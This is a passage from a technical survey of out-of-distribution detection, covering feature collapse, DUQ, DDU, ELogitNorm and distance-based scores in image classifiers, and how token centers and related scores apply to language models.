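The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture and the same familiar classes, but energy scores did no better than guessing on one, and plain Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing on the other. A detector chosen because it worked on one of these networks could therefore have been useless on the other.

How a network was trained seems to explain much of this. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Detection of unfamiliar images improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. This agrees with the reversal that Wang and colleagues had found on large datasets. Network size can't explain the pattern here, because all 56 networks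 had the same architecture.

Training recipes that raise accuracy further often blend training images or otherwise discourage extreme outputs. Krumpl and colleagues found that such training compresses the features and narrows the range of the top logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Detectors that rely on logits or particular activation patterns worsened most, while those based on the geometry or statistics of the features were less affected. The first ResNet-50 in the table is 80.9% accurate, so its developers probably used such a recipe, which could explain why the energy score failed.

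The subject of the images matters too. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) notes that post-hoc scores that do well on CIFAR and ImageNet get worse when all the training data come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans or satellite pictures. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) show how far the ranking of scores can shift even with the same network. They used CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, on everyday photographs and on microscope slides of bowel tissue, where the unfamiliar images were tissue types left out of the familiar set. The table shows AUROC in percent.

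| Test | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes against iNaturalist | 87.9 | 98.5 | 93.1 |
| ImageNet classes against textures | 94.6 | 99.0 | 95.4 |
| Tissue slides | 29.9 | 43.6 | 79.6 |
| Tissue slides, other scanners and sites | 34.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 |

Energy scores worked better than Mahalanobis distance on every set of photographs but worse on every set of slides. On the first set of slides, energy and softmax scores both fell below 50%, meaning they usually rated familiar tissue as stranger than unfamiliar tissue. On a further set from an unrelated source, no detector did much better than guessing.

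Wisell and Sekeh propose testing the detectors on labeled examples from the place where the system will run. Each detector gets a weight of $\max(0,\, 2A-1)$, where $A$ is its AUROC on those examples, so one that does no better than chance gets a weight of zero. On the first set of slides, combining nine detectors with equal weights gave an AUROC of 68.6%, and the new weights raised it to 78.7%. The full system, which also uses language models to choose which detectors to run on each image, reached 76.3%. Choosing at random with the same weights gave 76.6%, so the improvement came from the weights. Fifty labeled examples were enough to exclude the misleading detectors. But the examples must include unfamiliar tissue, so the weights can only reflect kinds of unfamiliar input that someone has already collected.

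## Why can an unfamiliar input land close to a learned center?

A network can map different inputs, including unfamiliar ones, to nearly the same feature vector. Van Amersfoort and colleagues called this feature collapse when they introduced DUQ, a radial-basis classifier, in 2020. All the scores in these comparisons are computed from the network's features, either directly or through the logits. If an airplane gets nearly the same feature vector as a dog, it also gets nearly the same distance to the dog center, logits and energy, and no threshold can separate the two.

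### Feature collapse in DUQ

DUQ's training pushes the radial score of the correct class toward 1 and the scores of the others toward 0. Earlier networks of this kind were hard to train because their centers were unstable, so DUQ computes each center as a moving average instead. After every batch of training images, it updates a running count $n_k$ and a running sum $m_k$ for class $k$:

$$n_k \leftarrow \gamma\, n_k + (1-\gamma)\,N_k, \qquad m_k \leftarrow \gamma\, m_k + (1-\gamma)\sum_i W_k f_i, \qquad c_k = \frac{m_k}{n_k}$$

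Here $N_k$ is the number of images of class $k$ in the batch, $f_i$ are their feature vectors, and $W_k$ is the learned matrix for that class. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each new batch has a weight of 1%, so the centers move slowly.

The loss and the updates use only training images. They don't determine where other inputs land, and the network can ignore anything that doesn't help it classify the training images.

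van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has two input coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from a few random flips, so the best classifier uses $x_1$ alone. Now the input (1, 1000) arrives, a thousand standard deviations from anything normal in its second coordinate. Suppose the network's only feature is $x_1$ itself. The positive class then has its center at about 0.8, the average of the positive values, and the strange input lies just 0.2 away. About three quarters of the familiar inputs in that class are farther from the center.

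Whether ignoring $x_2$ is a mistake depends on what it measures. A doctor would want to know about an unusual value if $x_2$ came from a patient's blood test, but the network is right to ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. We can't distinguish these cases from the labels, because the labels don't depend on $x_2$ in either one.

DUQ's remedy is a gradient penalty, an extra term in the training loss:

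$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_k K_k \Big\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The gradient measures how much the sum of the class scores $K_k$ changes when the input changes slightly. The two-sided penalty discourages large gradients, which would make the scores too sensitive to the input, and gradients near zero, which would make them insensitive. A one-sided penalty discourages only large gradients, so it doesn't penalize a network that ignores its input.

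The team tested all three variants on two moons, a toy dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was confident on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, which is ideal. Without a penalty, it was also confident in regions far from any training point, and the one-sided penalty was no better.

It isn't clear why the penalty works, and van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative. At any input, the penalty constrains the slope in only one direction. The two-moons data is two-dimensional, so there is one other direction in which the network could be insensitive. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, which leaves 3,071 such directions, so the two-moons result may be a poor guide to images.

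On images, the penalty made a large difference in one test and little in another. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, it raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy by about one point. An ordinary softmax network scored 90.6%, better than DUQ without the penalty, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities of five networks scored 93.3%. With clothing pictures as the familiar set and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar one, DUQ scored 95.5% with the penalty and 94.8% without it, both far above the softmax network's 84.3%.

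These results are mostly of historical interest now. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, retrained DUQ on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set. DUQ's AUROC was 85.9%, below the softmax's 89.4%. Training DUQ on CIFAR-100's hundred classes didn't converge.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

Later work states the aim of DUQ's penalty as a condition on the whole network. A network $f$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

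$$K_L\, d_I(x, y) \;\le\; d_F\big(f(x), f(y)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x, y)$$

where $d_I$ is a distance between inputs and $d_F$ a distance between feature vectors. The upper bound requires smoothness, meaning that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the features. The lower bound requires sensitivity, so different inputs must get different features. The network that used only $x_1$ satisfies the upper bound but not the lower one. It gives (1, 0) and (1, 1000) the same feature, although they are 1,000 apart.

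The condition is harder to interpret and to satisfy than it looks. If $d_I$ is the distance between pixel values, a brightened photograph of a cat can be farther from the original than a photograph of a fox in the same pose. A network that preserved those distances would be sensitive to the wrong differences, such as brightness. The network in one of the studies below also reduces a CIFAR photograph's 3,072 numbers to 640 features, and any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs identical features. The lower bound can therefore hold at best for a limited set of inputs, such as realistic photographs.

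In practice, designers encourage the condition with two devices. Spectral normalization rescales a layer's weights so that the layer can't stretch any distance by more than a set factor. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $a$ below 1, then

$$\lVert h(x) - h(y) \rVert \;\ge\; \lVert x - y \rVert - \lVert g(x) - g(y) \rVert \;\ge\; (1-a)\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

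With $a = 0.5$, a block preserves at least half of every distance. Ten such blocks in a row are guaranteed to preserve only about a thousandth, which is more than zero but a weak safeguard.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, used both devices in a system called DUE. Its output layer is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its reference points. For CIFAR-10 it learns ten of them. The team set the limit on stretching at 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. At that value $1-a$ is negative, so the inequality above guarantees nothing. They also acknowledge that the layers that shrink the image break the condition.

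The published evidence for the constraint mixes its effect with that of a change of network. With house numbers as the unfamiliar set, one earlier Gaussian-process system had an AUROC of 49.8% without the constraint and 95.9% with it. The unconstrained version still classified CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy, so you couldn't tell from its accuracy that its warnings were no better than chance. But that version used a VGG-19 without residual connections, while the constrained one used a Wide ResNet with them. An ordinary Wide ResNet with a softmax output scored 93.2% on the same test, which suggests that much of the 46-point jump came from the change of network. DUE scored 95.8%, and an ensemble of five networks scored 96.7%.

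DDU, introduced by Mukhoti and colleagues, is simpler. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class. Low total density under these Gaussians indicates an unfamiliar input, while high softmax entropy indicates an ambiguous one. DUQ can't reliably distinguish the two. In the earlier two-center example, the midpoint had a radial score of 0.61 for both classes. But with a $\sigma$ of 0.1, the value used in DUQ's image tests, its score would be practically 0, the same as for an input far from both centers.

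With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, DDU's AUROC was 97.9% against house numbers and 91.3% against CIFAR-100, compared with 94.4% and 89.4% for the softmax. On larger images, DDU wasn't accurate enough to be a usable detector. With ImageNet as the familiar set and the difficult ImageNet-O photographs as the unfamiliar one, its AUROC was 59.4% with a ResNet-50 and 63.2% with a wider version, while the softmax was at chance with both networks.

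### Collapse in the last layers

Recent evidence suggests that some of the lost information is still present earlier in the network. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) examines neural collapse, in which the features of familiar images of the same class shrink toward a single point late in training. This does not in itself harm a distance score, since center-based training tries to produce compact classes. It becomes a problem if unfamiliar images end up inside the same clusters.

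Jimenez and Katzfuss measured, at each layer, what share of the features' total variance lies within classes. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed the collapse until the final layer. Without it, the collapse began earlier, but some layers before that point already separated the classes about as well as the last one. Their method picks such a layer using only familiar images and fits the Gaussians there, without retraining the network.

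The tests used networks trained on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, with clothing pictures as the unfamiliar set. A ResNet-18 separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.99 with spectral normalization, without it, and with the earlier layer, so this pair of datasets is evidently too easy to show any benefit from spectral normalization. A VGG-16, which has no residual connections, improved from 0.93 to 1.0 with an earlier layer. Spectral normalization made the ResNet worse at telling ambiguous digits from clear ones, lowering its AUROC on that task from 0.97 to 0.84.

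Lee and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis score a lot in 2018 by adding distances from other layers, which fits with earlier layers being useful. Collapse probably does the most damage in the last layer, the only one that most later detectors use.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues benchmarked uncertainty methods in *probly* (November 2026). Ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network at detecting far OOD images on ImageNet. When the task was choosing which CIFAR-10 images people should label next, DUQ came close to the ensembles with just one network. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a sensitivity constraint, and the labeling task rewards finding ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones.

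### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Sensitivity constraints are based on the assumption that better training can fix collapse. Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic, because a classifier can learn to separate the known classes without learning the features that would distinguish an unknown one.

In one experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. They then gave it photographs of dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and whatever features it used to separate cats from vehicles, perhaps fur, are common to both animals. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

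Networks trained on all thousand ImageNet classes have much richer features. The team used two comparisons to divide the Mahalanobis score's errors into parts, testing four of these networks on three collections of unfamiliar images. No real detector could use these comparisons, because both require the unfamiliar test images in advance.

The first comparison uses an oracle, a linear classifier trained on familiar and unfamiliar feature vectors and tested on held-out ones. The gap between its AUROC and a perfect one counts as error from indistinguishable features. The second comparison restricts the Mahalanobis score to a few directions, computed from familiar and unfamiliar features together. Any improvement over the full score counts as error from irrelevant features.

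Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 75%, the restricted one 87% and the oracle 92%. Indistinguishable features then account for the 8 points between the oracle and 100%, irrelevant features for the 12 points between the ordinary and restricted scores, and other causes for the remaining 5.

In the real experiments, choosing the directions with this advance knowledge improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. In the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. So the last layer often contained enough information to detect the unfamiliar images, but the distance diluted it with directions in which the two groups looked alike. Ren and colleagues found the same dilution in 2021 and designed their relative Mahalanobis distance to correct it using only familiar data. The relative distance brought little or no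 improvement when Li and colleagues tried it on transformers with ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar set.

The useful directions also depended on the unfamiliar images. For one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes with few changes in style, made detection worse for textures and for photographs of plants and animals. A developer who tuned the distance on one collection could therefore make it worse at detecting unfamiliar images in another.

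Scores based on logits have the same problem, because the network computes its logits from the same features. Li and colleagues tested 14 models with ImageNet as the familiar set. For the top probability, the highest logit, the energy and the entropy, the average FPR95 was over 60%, so most unfamiliar images passed as familiar. On the striped texture class, these scores did about as well as guessing.

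They report a similar failure in text, though part of it is debatable. A language classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, so accepting its examples may be correct if a change in appearance alone shouldn't trigger an alarm.

A more accurate description of the familiar data doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The center that best describes the familiar data is 0, and distance from it gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it wrongly treats familiar inputs near −2 as suspicious. If we move the center far to the left, distance from it ranks inputs from left to right, and AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible value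 here. This center describes the familiar data badly, but it works because it happens to rank inputs by the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}/p_{\text{id}}$, which depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in a ResNet-50's ImageNet features. They gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis score with one that treats all directions equally. Detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved as the fit to familiar ones worsened.

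### How far the argument reaches

The experiment doesn't prove Li and colleagues' claim that the oracle's error is irreducible and that no method based on features can detect the images that cause it. The oracle is linear, whereas distance to the nearest center is nonlinear. Suppose familiar features form two clusters on a line, at −3 and 3, and unfamiliar ones gather at 0. Any linear score then ranks half of the familiar inputs above the unfamiliar ones and half below, for an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance to the nearest center separates the groups perfectly.

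A linear classifier is much more flexible in hundreds of dimensions than on a line, so the example exaggerates the problem. In practice, the best of six existing scores fell short of the oracle on all twelve models. The oracle is a reasonable estimate of what detectors could achieve with these features, and Li and colleagues describe it as a proxy. But it is not an upper bound, and it applies to only one layer of one network. An earlier layer may retain information that the last one has lost.

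The three-class network is also an extreme case. A network that has learned a thousand classes, or trained on billions of images, has had to represent far more of the differences between things. This is the main reply to Li and colleagues, and the large gains that Ren and colleagues got from a pretrained transformer support it.

Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, but they argue that it does so slowly in the hard cases. The largest model they tested was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. Even with this model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, and the existing scores were well below the oracle's.

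An AUROC near 95% would be good enough for some purposes, but it can still come with a high miss rate, as it did for the softmax score in the ODIN tests. Pretraining seems to have weakened the claim that these detectors rest on a fundamental error, at least in practice, but it hasn't removed their blind spots. None of these tests use images chosen to deceive the system, and inputs designed to mislead a detector can defeat distance scores too.

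### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

It is easiest to predict which features a model will lack when all its training images come from one domain, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. Tissue slides all have the same staining and come from the same sort of microscope, so a feature for "this is a stained slide" would be equally strong for every class. Training tends to discard that feature because it doesn't help the classifier. Without it, the model might place a satellite picture close to the center for a tissue type.

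*Beyond the Class Subspace* turns this into a theorem. Let $S$ be the set of directions that separate the classes, of which there are at most $C-1$ for $C$ classes. The theorem relies on two conditions. Familiar and unfamiliar feature vectors both lie almost entirely within $S$, with an average squared length outside it of at most $\tau^2$. Within $S$, the two groups differ by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Then the nearest-neighbor scores of the two groups satisfy

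$$W_1(\text{familiar scores},\ \text{unfamiliar scores}) \;\le\; L\,\varepsilon + 4L\,\tau^2, \qquad L \le 1$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the average amount the scores in one group would have to shift to match those in the other. If both $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ are small, the two sets of scores are nearly the same. The paper derives similar bounds for the softmax and energy scores, and argues that the usual regularized Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness.

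The theorem is more useful as an explanation than as a precise limit, because its $4\tau^2$ term is right for squared distances but the theorem is about unsquared ones. With $\tau = 0.1$ the term is 0.04, yet an input displaced by 0.1 outside $S$ can be 0.1 farther away. A step in the appendix uses a term proportional to $\tau$, which is safer.

A small $W_1$ also doesn't imply a poor AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If training has clustered the familiar images so tightly that their distances hardly vary, even a tiny gap could separate them from unfamiliar ones. The paper presents the theorem's bounds as a diagnosis, doesn't claim they are tight, and leaves open whether another scoring rule might recover the signal. The bounds are uninformative when features spread evenly over many directions or when unfamiliar inputs differ within $S$.

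The experiments covered eight single-domain datasets, with about a third of the classes held out in each. In six of them, the features occupied roughly as many directions as there were classes. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on six types of bowel tissue had an effective number of directions of 5.2 out of 2,048. In the other two, photographs of rocks and of waste, the images within a class varied so much that the features did not collapse in this way. Unfamiliar images nearly always had somewhat longer components outside $S$ than familiar ones did. This weak signal may be why the Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies directions of low variance, did much better on other domains than the energy score.

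The table gives Mahalanobis results averaged over the eight datasets. Each figure is the percentage of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so lower is better.

| Network | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.9 | 59.1 |
| DINOv2, as pretrained | 1.1 | 81.2 |
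| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned and teacher-guided | 21.5 | 64.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the small pretrained DINOv2 model detected images from other domains almost perfectly but was nearly useless at detecting a new tissue type among known ones. After fine-tuning on the known classes, it detected new tissue types better but lost much of its ability to detect images from other domains. This qualifies the case for pretraining, since developers usually fine-tune a pretrained network for their own task and may lose some of that ability.

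Teacher-guided training, the paper's remedy, also trains the network to predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes, which forces it to keep information about the domain. This nearly halved the ResNet-50's false alarms on other domains. It did little for DINOv2, presumably because the teacher and the student were the same kind of network. Contrastive training, which makes classes more compact, worsened the ResNet's Mahalanobis result on other domains from 25.6% to 32.0%. It had helped on CIFAR, so compact classes evidently do not always help.

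### A training loss that keeps more directions

Teacher-guided training needs a second network, whereas ELogitNorm is designed to limit collapse by changing only the loss. It extends LogitNorm, which divides each logit vector by its length during training so that the network can't reduce the loss simply by making its logits larger. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm has the side effect of pushing feature vectors toward the origin and into fewer directions.

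ELogitNorm divides the logits by a different number, the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class $k$ and each of the others:

$$D(f) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq k} \frac{|z_k - z_j|}{\lVert w_k - w_j \rVert}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight vector. In the earlier two-center example, the linear layer had weights (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The familiar input at (0.9, 0) has a logit gap of 3.6 and lies 0.9 from the boundary, so its scaled gap is 3.6/0.9 = 4. An input at (10, 0) has a logit gap of 40 and lies 10 from the boundary, so its scaled gap is 40/10 = 4. With two classes, moving an image farther out on the correct side therefore does not improve the scaled gap.

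Ding and colleagues explain the benefit by comparing where the two divisors are smallest. LogitNorm's divisor is smallest near a single point, the origin, which draws features together. In a network with 512 features and ten classes, ELogitNorm's divisor is zero throughout a 503-dimensional region, which leaves features much more room to spread out. This is a plausibility argument, but measurements support it by showing that the trained features were spread more evenly over many directions.

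The table shows FPR95 in percent, by the usual definition, first with ordinary training and then with ELogitNorm.

| Familiar images and score | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 48.2 → 26.5 | 31.7 → 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbor | 34.0 → 28.1 | 24.3 → 15.2 |
| ImageNet, softmax | 65.7 → 64.5 | 51.5 → 27.7 |

On CIFAR-10 the method helps with both kinds of unfamiliar image. On ImageNet it nearly halves the misses on far OOD images but hardly changes the misses on near ones. On one of the two near collections, the hard categories from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the miss rate rose slightly, from 74.5% to 76.9%. A loss that preserves more directions can only preserve what the network has learned, and the network may never have learned fine distinctions between similar classes.

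### Limits on what familiar data can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether any method trained only on familiar data could be sure to detect unfamiliar inputs. They used the standard of learning theory, under which a method learns the task if, for every unfamiliar source under consideration, its error approaches the lowest that its type of model can achieve as the training set grows.

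They proved that this is impossible in general. One obstacle is that the sources can overlap, so some inputs could come from either. Suppose that 10% of familiar photographs are blurry pictures of furry animals. A detector should probably flag such pictures if 90% of the unfamiliar photographs also look like that, but it should accept them if none do. The training data are identical in both cases, so collecting more can't show which rule is right. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which learning is possible, for example when the sources don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite.

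These results concern guarantees that must hold for every source. They don't determine how well a detector will do on the particular inputs a hospital or factory receives, and they are consistent with the good results on far OOD images. But sources overlap more often in a network's features than in the photographs themselves. Clear photographs of dogs and cats are distinct, yet their features overlap almost completely in the network that learned only airplanes, cats and trucks. A detector that uses those features therefore has to handle overlapping sources.

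## What does distance to a center mean at the output of a language model?

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are tokens, the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. At each step, the network reduces the text so far to a feature vector, and the output layer gives every token a logit. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The output layer has one vector per token, so any centers it has are for tokens such as "the", "dog" or the comma, not for subjects such as chemistry.

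In a classifier of cats and dogs, an airplane can be far from both centers because it belongs to neither class. A large distance rarely has that meaning in a language model. The vocabulary includes pieces small enough to spell almost anything, so the next token nearly always belongs to a known class, however strange the text is. When a feature vector lies very close to a token's center, the model strongly predicts that token, but it may still have learned little about the subject.

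### Settled tokens and familiar subjects

Suppose a model was trained on many texts that give Sydney, rather than Canberra, as Australia's capital. After "The capital of Australia is", its feature vector may be close to the center for "Sydney", which would complete a fluent but false sentence. Or suppose the text is "Take two tablets of brastolin twice a", where brastolin is an invented drug. The next word, "day", is easy to predict even though the drug's name was not in the training data.

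Conversely, a familiar text can leave the next token open. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, give an example from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by larger language models. More than half of its text sequences begin with "Once upon a time", so the phrase is very familiar to a model trained on them, but a comma follows it only about three quarters of the time.

Training therefore keeps this phrase away from the comma's center. Under harmonic loss, which turns inverse powers of distance into probabilities, a feature vector exactly on the center would give the comma a probability of 1. The loss would then be infinite whenever a story continued differently. The average loss is lowest when the comma's probability is 0.75. If one rival token gets the remaining 0.25 and the exponent is 28, the distances must satisfy

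$$\left(\frac{d_{\text{rival}}}{d_{\text{comma}}}\right)^{28} = \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3$$

The rival's center is then only about 1.04 times as far away as the comma's. By the triangle inequality, the two distances add up to at least the distance between the centers, so the feature vector is at least 49% of that distance from the comma's center. Even a model that has learned the phrase perfectly gives it a large minimum distance score, because the uncertainty is aleatoric and more training can't remove it.

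With such a high exponent, the raw distance is a poor measure even of whether the next token is settled. The comma reaches 99% against the same rival when the rival's center is only 1.18 times as far from the feature vector as the comma's center is. At that ratio, the vector's distance from the comma's center is still at least 46% of the distance between the two centers. So a vector very close to a center indicates that the token is settled, but the token may also be settled when the vector is far from every center.

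### Token vectors in ordinary language models

Most language models don't use harmonic loss. They have an ordinary linear output layer, often without biases, and its token vectors needn't be centers. Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0) and token B has (3, 0). A feature vector at (1, 0) lies on A, but the logits are 1 for A and 3 for B, so the model predicts B. In the earlier equivalence between squared distances and a linear layer, the biases compensated for the lengths of the centers. Without biases, a longer token vector can get a higher logit even when it is farther from the feature vector.

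*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) proves that stretching a feature vector leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged in such a layer, because it multiplies every logit by the same positive number. A model that always picks the top token would therefore make the same choice if the feature vector were ten times as long, even though the distances to the token vectors would be very different.

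Wu and Papyan tested whether training nevertheless turns token vectors into centers. In image classifiers, neural collapse shrinks each class toward a point and aligns the output layer's weight vectors with the class averages. Language models lack the usual conditions for this. They have more tokens than feature dimensions, some tokens are far more common than others, the same context can precede different tokens, and training usually stops after a few passes through the data.

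The pair trained more than 200 small language models on TinyStories, the largest with 205 million parameters. For each of 29,233 tokens, they averaged the feature vectors of all the contexts that came just before it. In larger models and with longer training, contexts with the same next token clustered more tightly around their average. Choosing the token with the nearest average also agreed more often with the model's choice. But the token vectors did not become better aligned with these averages. In these models, distance to a token's vector therefore differs from distance to the average context for that token, and only the averages resemble the class centers of an image classifier.

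### Language models trained with token centers

Harmonic loss is designed to make token vectors into centers. Baek and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 small, an early language model with 128 million parameters, on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The feature vectors had 768 dimensions, and the exponent in the loss was 28.

After 10,000 training steps, the loss on held-out text was 3.146 for the harmonic model and 3.159 for an ordinary GPT-2. Perplexity, the exponential of this loss, was about 23.2 and 23.5, which means that each model was on average about as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 23 tokens. The harmonic model's peak learning rate was ten times GPT-2's, which the team says partly explains its faster early progress. The experiment suggests that a small language model can work about as well with token centers as without them, but the 0.013 difference in loss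 is too small to show that it works better.

To measure how interpretable the model was, the team took pairs of related words, such as "jump" and "jumped" or "fasten" and "fastened". If the step from present to past is the same for both verbs, their four vectors form a parallelogram. For vectors $E$, the deviation from a parallelogram is

$$\frac{\lVert E_{\text{jump}} + E_{\text{fastened}} - E_{\text{jumped}} - E_{\text{fasten}} \rVert}{\sigma}$$

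where $\sigma$ is the typical length of a token vector. Baek and colleagues measured this in the two directions along which the vectors vary most. The harmonic model had smaller deviations for all twelve kinds of word pair they tried.

In the middle of the network, the harmonic model had more near-perfect parallelograms than the ordinary model, but also more very poor ones. It also tended to overlap the lowercase and uppercase forms of the same word, while the ordinary model kept them apart. This looks a little like feature collapse, although words that overlap in two plotted directions may still differ in the other 766. Small classifiers trained on the middle-layer features did equally well for both models at predicting whether a sentence was positive or negative, and about equally well at predicting whether it was grammatical.

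Baek and colleagues also argue that each center settles at a weighted average of the feature vectors of its own class. They treat the influence of other classes as negligible, which is reasonable when classes are well separated. This assumption is less secure for text, because the same words can belong to different classes depending on which token follows. "Once upon a time" belongs to the comma's class in a story where a comma comes next, but to another token's class in a story that continues differently.

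Miller-Golub and colleagues trained four language models from scratch on OpenWebText, replacing the Euclidean distance with other distances. The models were a GPT with 124 million parameters, a GPT with about 2 billion, a model in the style of Alibaba's Qwen, and BERT, which fills in missing tokens instead of continuing a text. Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, worked best overall for the smaller GPT and BERT, with low perplexity and steadier training. No distance gave a satisfactory balance for the Qwen-style model.

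The size of these gains is hard to judge because the main charts show scores relative to the Euclidean version. The paper also lists Minkowski distance with exponent 2 separately from Euclidean distance, and reports that Minkowski gave the Qwen-style model better perplexity while Euclidean gave it steadier training. These are the same distance by definition, so the difference must come from chance or implementation details, which is a reason for caution about the gains. In the two largest models, the training curves for the ordinary, Euclidean and Minkowski output layers were close together.

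The main text of the study defines probabilities by inverse powers of distance, but an appendix describes a softmax over negative distances for the language models. Under that rule, which IsoMax also uses, confidence can stay high far from the centers, where harmonic confidence falls. The study also counts features as more interpretable when a few directions explain most of their variance. ELogitNorm improved detection of unfamiliar inputs in image classifiers by spreading features over more directions, so features that are more interpretable by the study's measure could be worse for detection.

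Neither team tested whether distance to a token center can flag unfamiliar text, and no published study appears to have done so. Macêdo and colleagues' newsgroup experiment used text, but its classes were topics, not tokens. *AP-OOD* (2026) detects unfamiliar inputs to summarization and translation models from the features of the individual tokens in a text, not from their distances to output centers. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) comes closer by adding a final layer to pretrained language models that treats distance to the training set and distance to the decision boundary as separate signals. But the layer decides when to accept a classification, not which token comes next.

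### Two scores for ordinary language models

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) tests related scores on a different problem, detecting wrong answers. It adapts two detectors from image classification to ordinary language models. Neither requires retraining the model or generating several answers to compare.

NCI, short for neural collapse inspired, measures how closely the feature vector $z$ points toward the vector $w_{\hat c}$ of the top-scoring token $\hat c$:

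$$s_{\text{NCI}}(z) = \cos(w_{\hat c},\, z - \mu)\,\lVert w_{\hat c} \rVert$$

Here $\mu$ is an estimate of the average feature vector in training. NCI combines an angle with the length of the token's vector and is not a Euclidean distance, although Liu and colleagues describe it as proximity. If $\mu$ is zero and the layer has no biases, NCI equals the highest logit divided by the length of the feature vector.

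fDBD, short for fast decision boundary based detector, measures how far the feature vector would have to move before a rival token overtook the top one. For a rival $c$, with $b$ for the biases, the distance to that boundary is

$$\tilde D(z, c) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat c} - w_c)\cdot z + b_{\hat c} - b_c\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert}$$

The score divides each distance by $\lVert z - \mu \rVert$ and averages the results over the $k$ rivals with the highest logits. The average excludes most of the vocabulary because boundaries with irrelevant tokens, such as stray symbols, tend to be far away no matter what the model is unsure about.

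Suppose that the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Paris" with the vector (2, 0) and "Lyon" with (0, 2), and that $\mu$ and the biases are zero. The table compares three feature vectors, all of which make "Paris" the top token.

| Feature vector | Logits for Paris and Lyon | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled (3, 1) | 6 and 2 | 1.90 | 0.45 |
| Unsettled (3, 2.5) | 6 and 5 | 1.54 | 0.09 |
| Very long (30, 10) | 60 and 20 | 1.90 | 0.45 |

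Both scores are lower for the unsettled vector, as they should be, but neither distinguishes the very long vector from the settled one. IsoMax+ and Mahalanobis++ have the same limitation because they also discard length.

An answer has many tokens, so Liu and colleagues average the score over all $T$ steps:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s(z^t)$$

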